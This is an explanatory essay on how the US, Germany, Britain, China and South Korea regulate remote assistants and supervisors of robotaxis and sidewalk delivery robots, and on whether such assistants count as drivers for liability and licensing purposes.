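Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act in the summer. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reported that the bill would set national standards to keep automated cars from obstructing emergency crews. It would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and give NHTSA two years to write minimum performance standards. According to Legal 500's summary, the bill is unlikely to advance in the current Congress, though lawmakers could add it to a later transportation bill.

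In February 2026, a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would create federal safety standards and override state restrictions, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. A draft also barred states from demanding crash reports that a new national database already covered, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. If Congress overrode California's rules on remote staff without replacing them, the law would require less of these workers than it does now.

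Part of the difficulty is that companies already use remote assistance and remote driving, but governments have little understanding of the technical, operational and legal challenges, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving*, which describes a US research project.

### Germany, Britain and China

Other countries define this job differently. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, with a "technical supervisor" for each vehicle in operation. The supervisor can switch off the automation remotely and approve maneuvers the vehicle proposes. The supervisor need not watch continuously, because the law requires the vehicle to recognize when it needs a decision and request one early enough for the supervisor to make it. This requirement is more realistic than ordering a person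 to stay alert.

Germany's 2022 ordinance originally required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a similar technical qualification, which was a less convincing test of judgment. An engineer may understand a fault message better than most people, but that doesn't show they are good at interpreting a confusing street scene on a screen.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator to oversee trips on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it. The Act leaves most details to regulations, and the government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Regulators can still set standards for response times instead of staff numbers.

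Trial guidelines issued by China's Ministry of Transport in December 2023 let cities approve driverless taxis with remote safety officers, as long as each officer supervises no more than three vehicles. This ratio is close to the limit for careful watching in the experiments, and it makes sense if the officer is supposed to notice trouble, but it would be a poor rule for staff who only answer questions.

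### Sidewalk robots

US states usually call sidewalk robots "personal delivery devices" and regulate them separately from cars, with widely varying weight and speed limits. Washington State's 2019 law covers robots under 120 pounds that travel at up to 6 mph. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows robots of up to 550 pounds without cargo, at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas and 25 mph on roads. At those limits, a Pennsylvania robot has about 18 times the kinetic energy of a Washington robot when in a pedestrian area, and about 80 times when on a road.

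Washington's and Pennsylvania's laws treat the human role in much the same way. Both require an operator to control or monitor the robot and the company to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. Neither limits how many robots a person may monitor. If a monitor took 13 seconds to respond, the robot would travel 35 meters at Washington's speed limit and 145 meters at Pennsylvania's speed limit for roads.

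These laws, like Starship's descriptions of its own service, don't make clear what "monitor" means. It could mean watching live video or only watching a map with alarms, so a law that requires monitoring should specify which kind.

Since late 2023, South Korea has allowed robots on sidewalks if they have been tested and certified as safe under its Intelligent Robots Act. The Road Traffic Act counts these robots as pedestrians, and their operators must use the controls properly and not endanger others. This duty resembles a driver's and suits a handler with a controller. It is harder to apply to someone supervising more than 20 robots, as Baemin's operators do, because they may not have been looking at the one that caused trouble.

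### Is a remote assistant a driver?

Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, argues that anyone whose input can cause a crash is in some sense driving. He describes a Waymo car in San Francisco that entered an intersection after its remote assistant told it a red light was green. The car was involved in a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. A person in the car who decided to enter on red would be the driver, and Koopman sees no good reason for distance to change that. He thinks all current remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving.

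California's definitions give this argument some support. They define the driving task to include recognizing and classifying objects and events and planning maneuvers, as well as steering and braking. A remote driver is someone who performs any part of that task in real time. Deciding what color a traffic light is looks very much like recognition. Waymo apparently considers this part of the job important, since it tests its assistants for color blindness.

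The best legal answer is in the same document, which defines a remote assistant as someone who gives information or advice when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, and excludes remote driving from that role. A court would probably treat the specific definition as decisive. The DMV had aligned both definitions with SAE's J3016 standard after companies complained that its earlier wording did not match industry usage.

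Waymo argues on practical grounds that its assistants only answer questions and the software decides. It rejects even the comparison with airline dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. A driver has to keep a lookout, control speed and react to whatever happens next. It would be unreasonable to impose those duties on someone who sees one scene for a few seconds and has no brake pedal.

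Suppose a driver's view is blocked at a junction, and a passenger says the road is clear. The driver pulls out and another car hits them. The passenger made a serious mistake but was not driving, which supports Waymo's classification. The driver is also responsible for relying on the passenger, and Waymo says the driver is its software. If the software makes the decisions, then it also decided to act on a single unchecked answer about a red light or a school bus. Waymo can't consistently claim that its assistants only advise and then blame them for a crash.

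Koopman's argument is strongest when the software cannot independently check the human assistant's answer. The software can then reject the advice in name only, so the person in effect makes the decision. The argument is weaker when the assistant suggests a path and the car still checks it for obstacles. Koopman describes the work as a spectrum of roles, which fits the evidence better than his essay's title does.

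### What follows for liability and licensing

Whether the software or the remote assistant is the driver should matter less to an injured person than it seems to. If the software is the driver, the obvious party to sue is the company that built and runs it, and if the assistant is the driver, an employer is usually liable for its employees' mistakes at work. The difference could matter when the assistant is a contractor, which California allows, because companies can often avoid liability for a contractor's negligence. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the permit holder liable for its remote staff, whoever employs them. Germany already requires a vehicle's owner to insure the technical supervisor's liability as well.

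Calling a remote assistant a driver could do the most damage in criminal law. A prosecutor could then charge a person who saw one picture and had a few seconds to answer, rather than the company that worded the question. The Tempe case shows how easily blame can fall on one person, a pattern Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Koopman also warns that blaming "semi-disposable remote assistants" is unlikely to make roads safer, especially when they live outside the jurisdiction. Britain's Act is clearer about people inside the vehicle. It generally protects the person in charge from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself, and lets regulators act against the company.

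Koopman has the better case on the separate question of licensing. Lawmakers can require assistants to be competent without calling them drivers. An ordinary license shows that a person once drove a car acceptably, which has little to do with judging an unfamiliar scene from several camera views. California's certificates for each type of request are closer to what the job requires, but the company writes both the course and the test.

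A regulator could set the test itself, using recorded scenes whose correct answers it knows. The scenes could include school buses with their lights off, traffic signals in low sun, and questions with no safe answer, to see whether assistants admit that they can't tell. If a group of assistants answered 300 randomly chosen scenes without a mistake, the regulator could be about 95% confident that their error rate on such scenes was below 1%. It would have to mix the scenes into ordinary shifts, because people who know they are being tested will look more carefully than they do in the sixth hour of a night shift.
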